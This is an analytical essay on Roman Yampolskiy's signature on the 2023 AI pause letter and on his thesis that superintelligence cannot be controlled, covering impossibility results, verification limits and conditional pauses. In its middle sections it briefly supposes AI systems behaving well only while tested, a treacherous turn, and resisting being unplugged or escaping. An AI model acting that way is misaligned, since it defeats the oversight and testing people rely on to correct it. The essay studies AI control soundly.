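# Roman Yampolskiy's signature on the 2023 AI pause letter and the argument that advanced AI cannot be controlled

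## What did the March 2023 letter ask for, and what is known about Yampolskiy's signature?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that humans cannot indefinitely keep full control of AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. He signed "Pause Giant AI Experiments: An Open Letter" (the pause letter), which the Future of Life Institute, a think tank focused on large-scale risks from technology, published on 22 March 2023. The letter asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months and to use the time for safety work. Yampolskiy's argument, which he published before the letter appeared, implies that no amount of safety work would be enough, so his signature needs some explaining.

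He came to the subject from computer security. For his doctorate, finished in 2008, he wrote algorithms to detect programs that posed as human players in online poker and were a nuisance to casinos. In a 2024 *Q&A* with UofL News, his university's news service, he recalled realising that these bots would only become more capable. The university credits him with coining the term "AI safety" in a 2011 publication. It is his employer, so not the most neutral source on who was first, but the date places him in the field when, as he remembers it, such work had no funding and no journal to publish it. His 2024 book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, explains why he thinks humans are unlikely to be able to control the systems that AI companies hope to build.

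### Narrow AI, AGI, superintelligence and control

Narrow AI is AI built for one kind of task, such as playing chess or predicting protein structures. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human ability across most kinds of mental work. Definitions of AGI differ on the level of ability required. UofL News describes ability comparable to humans in most domains, while the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) describes systems that compete with the best humans at almost any task. Superintelligence is AI that is far more capable than humans across most kinds of mental work.

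In KET's *Artificial Intelligence*, a Kentucky television discussion from July 2023, Yampolskiy described narrow AI as a tool that helps a person do their taxes or win a chess game. A general system that could automate scientific research could also help design better AI, which is how he expects superintelligence to arrive. By then, he said, the software is an independent agent rather than a tool.

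In this debate, control means the lasting ability of humans to determine what an AI system does, or to stop it. Yampolskiy can accept that a company has control, in the everyday sense, of a chatbot it can switch off today. He doubts that anyone could keep that ability indefinitely over a system that learns and acts faster than they do.

### The text of the letter

The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. According to the institute's FAQ, the other signatories learned of the letter only when they were asked to sign. There is no sign that Yampolskiy was consulted, so the letter's wording is poor evidence of his views.

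The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) opens with the complaint that AI systems are becoming competitive with humans at general tasks, and that laboratories are racing to build ones that "no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control". Those three verbs match the three adjectives in the title of Yampolskiy's later book almost exactly. But the letter describes the state of the art in early 2023, which further research might improve, while Yampolskiy's claim concerns what any research could ever achieve.

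The letter then asked four questions, about machine-made propaganda, the automation of jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace humans, and the loss of control of civilisation. It said that unelected technology executives should not decide these matters. It also said that laboratories should develop powerful AI systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and the risks manageable, with more confidence required as the possible effects grow. The letter quoted OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which had written that independent review before training future systems might become important at some point, and said that this point had come.

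The letter's central demand was that all AI laboratories immediately pause, for "at least 6 months", the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model. Training, in which a model learns from data, happens before release, so the pause would have affected only the few companies able to build a stronger system, not existing products. The letter did not define "more powerful". Nine days later, the FAQ suggested using the total computation in a training run as a proxy, so that a pause could apply to every run above some threshold.

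The phrase "at least" makes six months a minimum, but the letter names no event that would end the pause. The letter has elements of both a fixed-term pause, which ends on a date whatever anyone has learned by then, and a conditional pause, which ends only when developers meet a stated safety requirement. The demand gives a number of months, while the general rule about confidence has no date and, read strictly, would forbid the next system until that confidence existed. The institute did not distinguish the two very carefully. Its FAQ restates the demand as a pause "for 6 months", without the "at least".

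The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for the design and development of advanced AI. Outside experts would audit these protocols, which should make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The drafters took that standard from law, and their footnote cites the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, under which AI systems should not pose "unreasonable safety risk". Neither phrase requires a mathematical proof of safety. Still, the clause on protocols is the hardest to reconcile with Yampolskiy's argument, because it assumes that adequate protocols can exist. A reader could accept that assumption for GPT-4's immediate successors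 and reject it for superintelligence, but the letter does not distinguish between them.

AI development in general would continue. The drafters wanted research to shift towards making existing systems more accurate, transparent and trustworthy, among other qualities. They also asked developers to work with policymakers to establish regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to identify synthetic content, auditing and certification, legal liability for harm, and public funding for safety research. The institute acknowledged in the FAQ that this work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", but argued that a pause could help gather the political will for it.

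The letter ends hopefully, saying that humanity "can enjoy a flourishing future with AI" and, having built powerful systems, can now spend an "AI summer" reaping the rewards while society adapts. As evidence that societies can hold back a dangerous technology, a footnote lists human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research (which can make pathogens more dangerous) and eugenics. The FAQ adds the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, before which biologists had halted certain experiments. They resumed that work once they had agreed on safety rules, whereas the halt on human cloning was never meant to be temporary.

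### The record of the signature

The best evidence that Yampolskiy signed is a PDF of the letter that the institute created on 5 May 2023, when it counted 27,565 signatures. A sample of the "most prominent signatories" includes "Roman Yampolskiy, Professor", with no university or signing date.

One reason for caution about the signature is that the letter leaked on social media before its planned release and, according to the FAQ, some people maliciously added names that did not belong there. The institute said on 31 March that it had improved its checks and every name at the top of the list was genuine. It made the PDF five weeks later, and the sample of prominent names there looks like the same top portion. The institute also knew Yampolskiy well. It had interviewed him for its podcast in 2021 and did so again three weeks after it made the PDF, so a false entry would have been easy to notice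 and correct.

Yampolskiy's later remarks are only weak evidence that he signed. In the 2024 interview with UofL News, he mentioned open letters by thousands of scientists who agreed with "our message". But he recalled a comparison with nuclear weapons and a call to make AI risk a global priority, which fits the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023 better than the pause letter. Even without that remark, he almost certainly signed the pause letter. The date is uncertain. He may have signed before publication, when the institute was approaching researchers privately, or at any time up to 5 May.

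Yampolskiy's reasons for signing are unknown, and no statement of them from March to June 2023 has come to light. The obvious place to look is the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode of 26 May, *Roman Yampolskiy on Objections to AI Safety* (2023). Its published list of topics includes objections to AI safety, impossibility results (arguments that no method of a given kind can reach a given goal) and how much risk civilisation should accept. The list does not include the letter, although a conversation of more than an hour and a half may have touched on it. In the KET discussion in July, he complained that scientists and politicians were not doing enough, but did not bring up the letter. He was not among the eight prominent signatories whose statements the institute collected that September.

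The closest thing to a reason for the signature comes from Daily Philosophy's *Roman Yampolskiy on the dangers of AI*, an undated interview that seems to predate the letter, judging from its references to the pandemic and to early AI coding software. In it he said that the control problem was unlikely to be solvable and that he had no answer to it, but he favoured slowing down somewhat to "buy a little time" to look for answers. He said AI research made tremendous progress every six months, while safety research mostly found new ways that would not work. He also doubted that laws against building potentially general systems could succeed, since nobody can reliably tell them from narrow ones. These views may explain why he signed, but that is an inference, because he was talking about slowing down in general and not about this letter.

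A signature also does not show agreement with every clause. Two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, wrote to 143 early signatories and received contributions from 37, of whom they interviewed 21. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told them he "disagreed with almost every line". In a shorter account for Communications of the ACM, Struckman and Kupiec reported that signatories had hoped to alert developers, regulators and the public. The sample is small and consists of people willing to talk, so we cannot infer from it what Yampolskiy was thinking. It does show that many people signed despite doubting much of the letter. Others with bleak expectations did not sign. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, refused because he thought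 the letter asked for too little.

Yampolskiy reached his pessimistic conclusion about controlling AI well before he signed the letter. His paper "On Controllability of AI" appeared in 2020. The Future of Life Institute also knew his position, having covered the argument in its podcast episode *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI*, dated 20 March 2021, almost exactly two years before the letter. A journal version of the paper followed in 2022 in the *Journal of Cyber Security and Mobility*, according to Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*.

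### What came of the letter

The letter had more than 1,800 signatures by the end of the second week, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The Future of Life Institute counted more than 30,000 by September 2023, and its web page for *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) showed 31,810 in August 2026. Struckman and Kupiec report over 50,000 in the first two months, which conflicts with the institute's own count for May.

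No pause followed. Fortune (2023) reported that Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, told a conference in France in June that he had not thought anyone would agree to a pause and had wanted to put his view on record. Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the institute and helped to organise the letter, told the journalist Reed Albergotti (2023) in September that he had never expected an immediate pause either (*Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*). He said his main aim had been to make people feel safe asking whether AI development should slow down, because many who were worried feared looking like scaremongers.

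Tegmark was speaking after the fact. In its March FAQ, his institute had said the "central hope" was that the racing companies would pause and coordinate. The organisers could have hoped for a pause without expecting one, so the two accounts are compatible, but they leave some doubt about how literally the organisers meant the six months.

The letter drew a lot of public attention. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) points to hearings in the US Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law, though the letter was hardly the only cause. In the same collection, Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI researcher who had also signed, objected that there had been plenty of talk but no new laws, and that no major company had committed to disclosing its training data.

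On 28 September 2023, just over six months after the letter, Yampolskiy addressed Kentucky legislators. The slides for that talk, *Future with AI* (Yampolskiy, 2023), do not mention the letter. In them he asks how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence, and lists four possibilities: the problem is solvable, partially solvable, unsolvable or undecidable. A later slide is titled "Uncontrollable".

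## Why does Yampolskiy argue that advanced AI cannot be controlled?

Yampolskiy's uncontrollability thesis is that humans cannot keep full control of AGI or superintelligence indefinitely. To support it, he distinguishes several kinds of control and argues that under each, humans lose either their safety or their authority. He also gathers results from mathematics, computer science and other fields that, in his view, rule out abilities a controller would need, such as predicting a system or verifying it (showing, ideally by proof, that it meets its specification). *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) sets out both arguments and concludes, more narrowly, that no controllable design for superintelligence exists. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with his statement earlier in the paper that nobody knows the status of the control problem "with any degree of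 confidence".

### What he means by control

Yampolskiy defines the control problem with the same question he later put to Kentucky legislators, which covers both control and safety. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast in 2021, he said control means that humanity as a whole can undo any change it dislikes, and safety means that it faces no existential danger, torture or similar harm. The 2022 paper sets a higher standard, defining complete control as the ability to set every relevant aspect of the system, including its moral code and even its intelligence, for example to an IQ between 70 and 80. People could fall well short of complete control over an AI system and still be able to switch it off easily.

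He also limits the analysis to what he considers the likely worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, reasoning that a solution for the hardest case would cover the easier ones. But a failure in the hardest case tells us much less about the easier ones, most of which he leaves to future work. He accepts that a program that plays tic-tac-toe is fully controllable. The paper's argument therefore applies more to self-improving superintelligence than to an AGI that merely matches human ability.

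### Four ways to stop a car

Suppose a passenger in a self-driving car says "Please stop the car!" Yampolskiy uses the car's response to distinguish four kinds of control.

| Kind of control | What the car does | His objection |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a highway | It follows dangerous and contradictory orders |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder | It guarantees neither safety nor control |
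| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and pulls in at a rest stop | It guarantees neither safety nor control |
| Delegated | Waits for no order and stops at a gym, because the passenger could use a workout | The AI is in charge |

Yampolskiy argues against explicit control with a paradox modelled on the sentence "This sentence is false". If an AI is given the order "Disobey!", it disobeys by obeying, and if it refuses, it has also failed to follow the order. So no system can carry out every possible order. That is true, but the order itself is faulty, and humans would lose little if the system replied that it made no sense. The example of the braking car is a better objection, since a perfectly obedient machine is as dangerous as the person giving the orders, who may be careless or malicious.

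Yampolskiy rejects delegated control by examining Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI do what humans would want if they knew more and thought faster. He argues that an AI serving these improved humans would have to impose their values on present humans or replace present humans with them. He compares the best outcome to being a baby, whose parents may love it and look after it well but do not take orders from it.

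The paper gives far less space to implicit and aligned control, though they are closest to what safety researchers hope to build. Yampolskiy treats them as intermediate points that trade safety against control. When von Wendt and Ellen posted a summary of the paper on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, one commenter criticized this step. The commenter agreed that controlling superintelligence raises severe problems, but thought the arguments used key words in odd senses, handled two extreme cases poorly and covered the rest with little argument. Another reader, Linda Linsefors, thought the summary had picked some of the paper's weakest material and undersold its survey of impossibility results from other fields.

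The commenter is right that a system between the two extremes might offer enough safety and enough authority, even if neither extreme offers both in full. Yampolskiy partly concedes this when he writes that a system at some balance point could be very beneficial and present "only a limited degree of risk". For existential risks, however, he denies that partial safety is worth much, so his argument depends on whether anything less than perfect safety is enough.

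### Explaining, predicting and verifying

The other half of Yampolskiy's case concerns what humans would have to know. He said in the 2021 podcast that people can control a system only if they understand what it is doing and why, and what it is likely to do next.

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, claims that an advanced AI could not accurately explain some of its decisions, and that people would not understand some of the explanations it could give. On the podcast he gave the example of a bank's neural network that weighs a hundred facts about a loan applicant. The applicant hears "bad credit", which covers only one or two of those facts. The only complete explanation is the network itself, which a person could not understand. The host, Lucas Perry, objected that parents also give children simplified explanations, and the children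 may still be in good hands. Yampolskiy agreed, but said that anyone in the child's position has given up control. Readers who care more about human welfare than human authority will find that loss of control much less alarming than he does.

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues by contradiction that no person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. If someone could, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as intelligent as the superintelligence, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. He points out that the developers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, did not know which moves it would make, only that it would try to win.

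According to the same paper, people may still be able to predict outcomes, and to predict individual actions better than chance. Control may not require predicting every step. Deep Blue's engineers, for example, could unplug it without knowing its next move. The main concern is a system whose unpredictable steps include a way to stop people from unplugging it, but the proof does not show that every superintelligence would look for one.

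The argument about verification goes back to *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (Yampolskiy, 2016). A proof is only as trustworthy as the person or program that checked it. That checker may be faulty, so it needs its own checker, which needs another, and so on without end. In practice the chain typically stops at a human, whose mind nobody can verify. Extra checks raise confidence but never bring it to 100%. Having a program verify itself doesn't solve the problem, because a bug could lead it to wrongly certify itself as correct.

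This regress applies equally to bridge design and school arithmetic, where people accept it, so Yampolskiy needs a reason why AI is different. He gives three. A learning system may rewrite its own code after it has been checked. A controller would have to be at least as intelligent as the system it controls, so humans would need a safe superintelligence before they could build one. The third reason is the harm a single mistake could do.

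### A billion decisions a second

In 2021, Perry asked whether very high confidence might be enough without certainty. Yampolskiy replied that a system making a billion decisions a minute would fail on the first day even if its failure rate were small. In a June 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*), he said that verification might reach 99.9% and that more resources could push it higher, but that a system making a billion decisions a second for a hundred years will still run into a problem.

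A century has about 3.2 × 10⁹ seconds, so the system would make about 3.2 × 10¹⁸ decisions. Yampolskiy did not give an error rate for this example, but suppose the system averages one error per 10¹⁸ decisions, a rate far lower than any engineer could demonstrate by testing. It would then be expected to make about three errors over the century. If the errors are independent, the chance of none is e^(−3.2), or about 4%.

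This shows that the system will probably make a mistake. Yampolskiy's argument for disaster also assumes that one error can be catastrophic. He told Fridman that the victim of a computer break-in can get a new credit card, but humanity can't be replaced. His conclusion depends heavily on this assumption. If only one error in a million were beyond recovery, the same calculation would put the risk of catastrophe over the century at about three in a million.

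It is also doubtful that the errors are independent. A single flaw often causes many failures together, and for a given average number of errors, this clustering makes an error-free century more likely. But Yampolskiy also fears what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so. That change would be deliberate, so a count of random errors can't be used to estimate how likely it is.

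*Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs the premises of the interview and identifies one that Yampolskiy left unstated, that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. This is hard to dispute, but safety may not require bug-free software. As he acknowledged to Fridman, banks and casinos manage reasonably well with imperfect software. He thinks this is because their systems are narrow, and because people survive the failures and repair the damage.

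### What the theorems cover

The best-known theorem in the 2022 paper is Rice's theorem of 1953, which extends Alan Turing's work on the halting problem. Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. A perfect safety checker would make this possible. For any program, someone could build a second one that runs the first and does something harmful once it stops. To classify the second program as safe or harmful, the checker would have to determine whether the first one stops, so a perfect checker cannot exist. Rice's theorem generalises this result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute.

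The theorem shows that no single algorithm works for all programs, but it may still be possible to prove that a particular program is safe, and engineers can choose to write programs that they know how to prove things about. Stuart Russell, whom Yampolskiy quotes, makes this objection, arguing that the task is to design a safe machine rather than judge one that arrived from outer space.

Yampolskiy accepts the point in theory but replies that few researchers work on safety. A top machine-learning conference draws about 10,000 people, while a safety workshop there draws perhaps 100. He estimates that even if safety researchers were ten times as productive as the others, they would have about a 9% chance of building the first AGI. The other 91% of the time, humanity would face what he calls an arbitrary AI. But he is using "arbitrary" to describe an AI whose developers did not think about safety,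 whereas in Rice's theorem it means that a method must handle every program. Such carelessness is a good reason to worry, but it does not prove that advanced AI cannot be controlled.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, agree that no general test for alignment can exist, but argue that engineers could build provably aligned systems from a finite set of proven operations. They would also require the system to stop after a finite number of steps. Safety would then come from the architecture, so engineers would not need to inspect an unknown model afterwards.

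In a recent reply, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) allows that a verifier may be able to certify one fixed system at one moment. But he proves that no algorithm can determine in general whether a safety property will survive the system's next change to itself. Using a second AGI to check the first does not help, because the second would need a supervisor too. The result makes Yampolskiy's regress more exact, but it still concerns a general procedure. It also depends on defining AGI as a system capable of open-ended self-modification. Developers could build a system that matches humans at most mental work without allowing it to rewrite itself, though Gumbau Mezquita would say that such a system was not general.

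In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) list dozens of results and grade whether each has been proved. They mark unverifiability as proved and unexplainability as not proved. They mark the unpredictability of superhuman AI as proved, but query the definition of "superhuman". They also count the uncontrollability of AI as proved, but not rigorously, and only "under degenerate conditions". They conclude that the deductive results rule out guarantees of 100% security.

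The survey also weakens an argument that the 2022 paper bases on the good regulator theorem from control theory. The theorem states that the simplest optimal controller of a system must contain a model of that system. Yampolskiy reasons that people cannot model a superintelligence and so cannot control one. But Brcic and Yampolskiy note that the theorem covers only optimal control, and a controller can be good enough without being optimal.

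### The 99.9% estimate

The number most often associated with Yampolskiy is a 99.9% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. In the 2024 interview, Fridman was the one who gave the figure, introducing his guest's estimate as "99.99 and many more nines". When Fridman asked for the probability of extinction within a hundred years, Yampolskiy replied that controlling superintelligence is like building a "perpetual safety machine", and as impossible as perpetual motion. When he said "99.9" himself in that conversation, he was describing how much assurance verification might give. The extinction figure is probably best read as "almost certain", since he gave no calculation for it in his answer.

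The reliability argument cannot supply one either, because its result depends heavily on the error rate. A rate of one error in 10¹⁸ decisions gives a 96% chance of at least one error in a century. That chance rises to 99.9% if the rate is slightly more than doubled, and falls to about 3% if the original rate is divided by 100. These are the chances of any error, and most errors may be harmless.

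Losing full control is also different from going extinct. In the 2022 paper, Yampolskiy writes that loss of control "doesn't necessarily mean existential risk", only that the superintelligence decides everything. He told Fridman that humans might survive like animals in a zoo, alive and safe but with no say. To put the probability of extinction this century at 99.9%, someone must be almost sure that developers will build superintelligence in time, that they will lose control of it, and that it will then kill everyone. If the three steps were equally likely, each would need a probability of about 99.97%, given the ones before it. The argument that advanced AI cannot be controlled mainly concerns the second step.

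### Who has to prove what, and for how long

Yampolskiy usually tells sceptics that they have the burden of proof backwards. He told Fridman that carmakers and drug companies must show their products are safe before selling them, and that AI developers should have to do the same. In the 2022 paper, he writes that no one has a control mechanism that would scale to superintelligence, or even an idea for a prototype that might work, and that researchers who expect to find one are offering opinions.

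This is a reasonable rule for deciding what companies may build, and would be even if the uncontrollability thesis were false, but it is not evidence for the thesis. Yudkowsky, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, points out that anyone who calls safe AI impossible is making a claim about every possible design, which a single counterexample would refute. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom Yampolskiy also quotes, thinks that early failures are weak evidence of a problem's difficulty unless they produce a proof of impossibility. A lack of working methods is a good reason for caution, but we cannot infer from it whether someone will find one in fifty years.

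Fridman also objected that AI improves in steps and that engineers will see dangers early enough to build defences. Yampolskiy agreed that they could keep up "for a while", but not indefinitely. In his view, the gap in intelligence eventually becomes too wide, and the defender has to guard every opening because an attacker needs only one.

The word "indefinitely" makes his claim easier to defend. If the risk of losing control stays at 1% a year, the chance of avoiding it for a century is about 37%, and over a long enough period that chance falls to nearly zero. But if the risk started at 1% and halved each year, the total risk would stay below 2%, even though no single year would be perfectly safe. A system that is never 100% safe is therefore not certain to fail. Yampolskiy expects the yearly risk to rise, because the systems grow more capable while people stay much the same and, he thinks,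 extra money buys less progress in safety than in capability. This forecast about research may be right, but he has not proved it.

### What computer-checked proofs and tests can show

Mathematics now provides a partial exception to the idea that a controller must be as clever as the thing it controls. In 2024 AlphaProof, an AI system from Google DeepMind, solved three problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. It writes its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The checker did not need to be able to find the proofs itself. It could still contain a bug, so the regress remains, though few mathematicians will worry about that.

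The method works because a theorem is an exact statement. The claim "This system will not harm anyone" is too inexact to prove in the same way, and checking it would require facts about people and the physical world. Yampolskiy made this point to Fridman while praising *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 proposal whose contributors include Russell and Yoshua Bengio. He said he could not tell whether the person opposite him was happy or sad, so he did not see how to write a proof about it.

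Testing an AI system does not require a proof, but it also has limits. Yampolskiy told Fridman that a test can catch a system lying, but no test can rule lying out, because a system may behave well when it knows that someone is testing it. Gumbau Mezquita formalizes this worry by proving that, for any limited scheme of checks that does not arbitrarily reject correct evidence, some sequence of self-modifications passes every check while the system keeps violating the safety property. The proof does not show that a real system would follow such a sequence.

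Good test results are useful evidence about a model that developers can retrain or withdraw, but they do not show how a superintelligence would act when it had a real chance to escape. Bad results would not prove Yampolskiy right either, because they would be about today's models and methods, and his thesis is about every method anyone could ever devise.

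## Why would someone who holds that view sign a six-month pause?

If the uncontrollability thesis is true, no method will ever keep humans in lasting control of a superintelligence, including any protocol that laboratories write in six months. Yet the pause letter presents the pause as time to write such protocols. Yampolskiy therefore signed a plan whose main task, by his own argument, nobody can complete for the systems that worry him most.

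Someone who holds that view can want laboratories to stop training without believing they will use the time well. Safety protocols might also work for the next few models even if they could never work for superintelligence. Signing therefore doesn't quite contradict the view, but it is unclear what Yampolskiy thought a pause was for. He may have wanted a pause that ends only when control is possible, and taken the letter as a step towards one. Or he may think any delay is worth having. He has made remarks that support each explanation, nearly all of them after he signed.

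### "Not time, but capabilities"

In June 2024, Lex Fridman asked Yampolskiy on his podcast whether he favoured pausing AI development "for six months or completely". Yampolskiy chose neither and said the condition should be "not time, but capabilities", so developers would pause until they could do certain things. If he is right that they never will, the pause "becomes a permanent ban". If his opponents are right, developers can go ahead as soon as they have those capabilities. This is his fullest known answer on what a pause should look like.

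Fridman then asked whether anyone could write the capabilities down. Yampolskiy described a toolbox, in which developers would need to be able to:

- explain everything about the system's design and workings
- predict its intermediate steps as well as its final goal
- control it, whether through direct orders, a hybrid arrangement or an AI that acts as an ideal adviser (he did not mind which, as long as it worked)
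- verify it
- communicate with it without ambiguity, which ordinary human language does not allow

Yampolskiy has argued that people cannot fully explain, predict, control or verify a superintelligence, so for him this conditional pause, though it sounds even-handed, amounts to a ban from the first day. A developer could reply that the list of conditions demands too much, since people can switch off a machine without predicting everything it will do. Someone who thought partial explanations and a reliable off switch were enough would write a shorter list, and their pause might end. The disagreement about whether control is possible thus becomes a disagreement about what belongs on the list. Yampolskiy also did not say who would judge whether developers had met the conditions.

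A month later he told UofL News that nobody should develop general superintelligence until a company or scientist can prove that a safety mechanism scales to any level of intelligence. He said work on narrow AI could continue. The letter's threshold was much lower, at systems more powerful than GPT-4.

Yampolskiy gave Fridman this answer 15 months after the letter. Fridman had asked about policy, and Yampolskiy did not mention his signature. He described the pause he would have designed in 2024 without saying why he signed the letter in 2023.

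### Evidence from 2023

The Future of Life Institute's May 2023 podcast episode with Yampolskiy has a chapter on whether early AI safety research was useful. His answer would be relevant to whether he expected a pause to help, but the published chapter list does not include it, and none of the chapter titles mention a pause.

One of the slides Yampolskiy showed Kentucky legislators that September, "Tools for Controllability", lists explainability, comprehensibility, predictability, verifiability and unambiguous communication. This is almost the same list he gave Fridman, so he had most of his conditions ready within about six months of the letter. However, in the slides he presented them as tools, not as conditions for ending a pause.

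The official record of the meeting, the Kentucky Legislature's *Minutes of the 4th Meeting of the 2023 Interim* (2023), comes a little closer. According to the minutes, he warned that any solution must have those five properties. When a senator asked about legislation, he declined to recommend anything specific, but he suggested giving companies incentives to make money from existing technology instead of rashly developing newer systems. That suggestion resembles the letter's "AI summer".

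According to the minutes, he also said that the key is to learn from AI systems over time and deploy more capable ones that meet acceptable safety standards. This is far more hopeful than his papers, but it is a clerk's summary of a short answer and may omit a qualification. The minutes do not mention a pause, but he wrote in his slides that he was there to inform and was not a lobbyist, so the omission is weak evidence about what he wanted.

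### Four cases

What a pause achieves depends on whether control is achievable and on what ends the pause.

| | Fixed-term pause of six months | Conditional pause |
|---|---|---|
| **Control is achievable** | Averts disaster only if the missing methods arrive during the extra months | Ends when developers have the methods, however long that takes |
| **Control is not achievable** | Postpones the danger by six months at most | Never ends, so it amounts to a permanent ban |

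A fixed-term pause delays the date on which developers would build superintelligence. The delay changes the outcome only if they learn how to control superintelligence during it. If they would have known how by the original date, the pause was unnecessary, and if they learn only after the delayed date, it was too short.

A six-month delay would make the difference only if a way to control advanced AI were found within six months of the date the AI would otherwise have been built. If the discovery were equally likely to come at any time in the thirty years after that date, the probability would be one in sixty, or about 1.7%. If control is impossible, no finite delay is long enough. A conditional pause lasts until developers are ready, so it would never end if they never are.

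The actual delay would probably have been shorter than six months. The pause would have stopped only the largest training runs, so companies could have kept improving their algorithms and buying chips, then caught up quickly. The table also holds only if everyone obeys and nobody misjudges the condition. If regulators lift a conditional pause on mistaken evidence, it is in effect a fixed-term pause whose length nobody knew beforehand.

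A six-month pause is worth something even if control is impossible, which is the worst case for a fixed-term pause. If superintelligence would kill all eight billion people, a six-month delay would give them a combined four billion more years of life. That is a reason to prefer the pause to nothing, but the pause would not remove the danger.

The six months might be better spent building political support for a longer halt than writing safety protocols. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats a short national pause as preparation for a long moratorium, because the pause would increase political will and bring in more people to work on the open questions. Governments could lift the moratorium once there was justified confidence that advanced AI would not cause a catastrophe. Under this plan, a fixed-term pause is useful even if control is impossible, provided that the moratorium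 replaces it before it expires. There is no evidence that Yampolskiy had such a plan in mind when he signed, but it would have given someone with his views a sensible reason to sign.

### Was the letter's pause already conditional?

The letter gives some support to a signatory who wanted a conditional pause. It called for a pause of at least six months and said that powerful AI systems should be developed only once people are confident that their effects will be positive and their risks manageable. Together with the "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" clause, this suggests that laboratories should not resume training until adequate protocols exist. Someone who thinks such protocols can never exist for superintelligence could sign the letter as a ban on superintelligence.

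The letter, however, says that laboratories should use the pause to write the protocols, not that the pause lasts until the protocols are ready. Laboratories that tried for six months and failed could have resumed training and fairly said that they had met the central demand. The Future of Life Institute did set an explicit exit condition in its 2025 statement on superintelligence, which rules out ending the prohibition before there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

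The letter's standard of proof, beyond a reasonable doubt, is also lower than Yampolskiy's because it allows some doubt to remain. He told Fridman that 90% safety would not be enough for superintelligence and that people would need "a hundred percent indefinitely". The clause does make the letter partly conditional, but an honest auditor could find the condition met and let training resume while Yampolskiy still objected.

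### The value of delay

The other explanation is that if delay is good in itself, a pause is worth supporting even when its official purpose cannot be achieved. This holds whether or not the letter contains a condition.

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yampolskiy asked himself whether he strongly supported AI regulation and answered "Yes, of course," because red tape slows companies down and moves money from computing to lawyers. He supported it even though he called many limits on the size of training runs "safety theater". He said that the limits' key terms are vague, that regulators have no meaningful way to monitor a training run while it is under way, and that a pause in one country does not bind another. The largest training runs in 2024 were comparable in cost and staff to the Manhattan Project, but if the necessary computing power ever fits on a desktop, "any kid in the garage" could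 train a dangerous model.

He repeated the point to UofL News, saying he strongly encouraged "pointless government red tape" that he would normally oppose. He also suggested that people stop paying for AI subscriptions and stop supplying free training data, telling them, "You are buying us time."

Someone can consistently call a rule unenforceable and expect it to slow AI development if the two claims concern different developers. A large company has lawyers, investors and a known address, so it will spend money on complying even with a badly written rule. A hobbyist or a foreign laboratory may ignore it. Such a rule can delay the leading companies for a few years without preventing superintelligence, and Yampolskiy claimed only that it could cause a delay.

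He was less consistent about boycotts. Asked about ChatGPT in universities, he told UofL News that anyone who does not embrace existing generative AI will become obsolete, "previous answer notwithstanding". But a person who gives up these tools alone becomes less competitive and barely delays AI development. A company that stops alone has the same problem, which is a good argument for asking all of them to stop together, as the letter did.

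A common objection to pausing is that careful developers lose their lead to careless ones. The Future of Life Institute replied in its FAQ that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. Yampolskiy needs that reply less. He told the Kentucky legislators that it will not matter who controls a future superintelligence, because it will be an independent agent. If even a careful laboratory cannot control it, humanity is no less safe when that laboratory loses its lead. On this point, a pause is easier for him to support than for people who expect a careful developer to succeed.

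Delay could still do harm by making people complacent. If voters believe that regulators have made AI safe, they may stop asking for anything stronger. Yampolskiy argues that small AI accidents work like vaccines, because people see that they survived and carry on. A six-month pause that ended without incident could have a similar effect and make a second pause harder to get. He did not apply this argument to pauses when he discussed regulation with Fridman, but it weakens the case for supporting every delay.

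### Why Yudkowsky refused

Eliezer Yudkowsky shared much of this pessimism but did not sign. In a TIME essay published on 29 March 2023, he wrote that the six-month moratorium would be better than none and that he respected everyone who had signed, but he thought the letter understated the danger and was "asking for too little to solve it".

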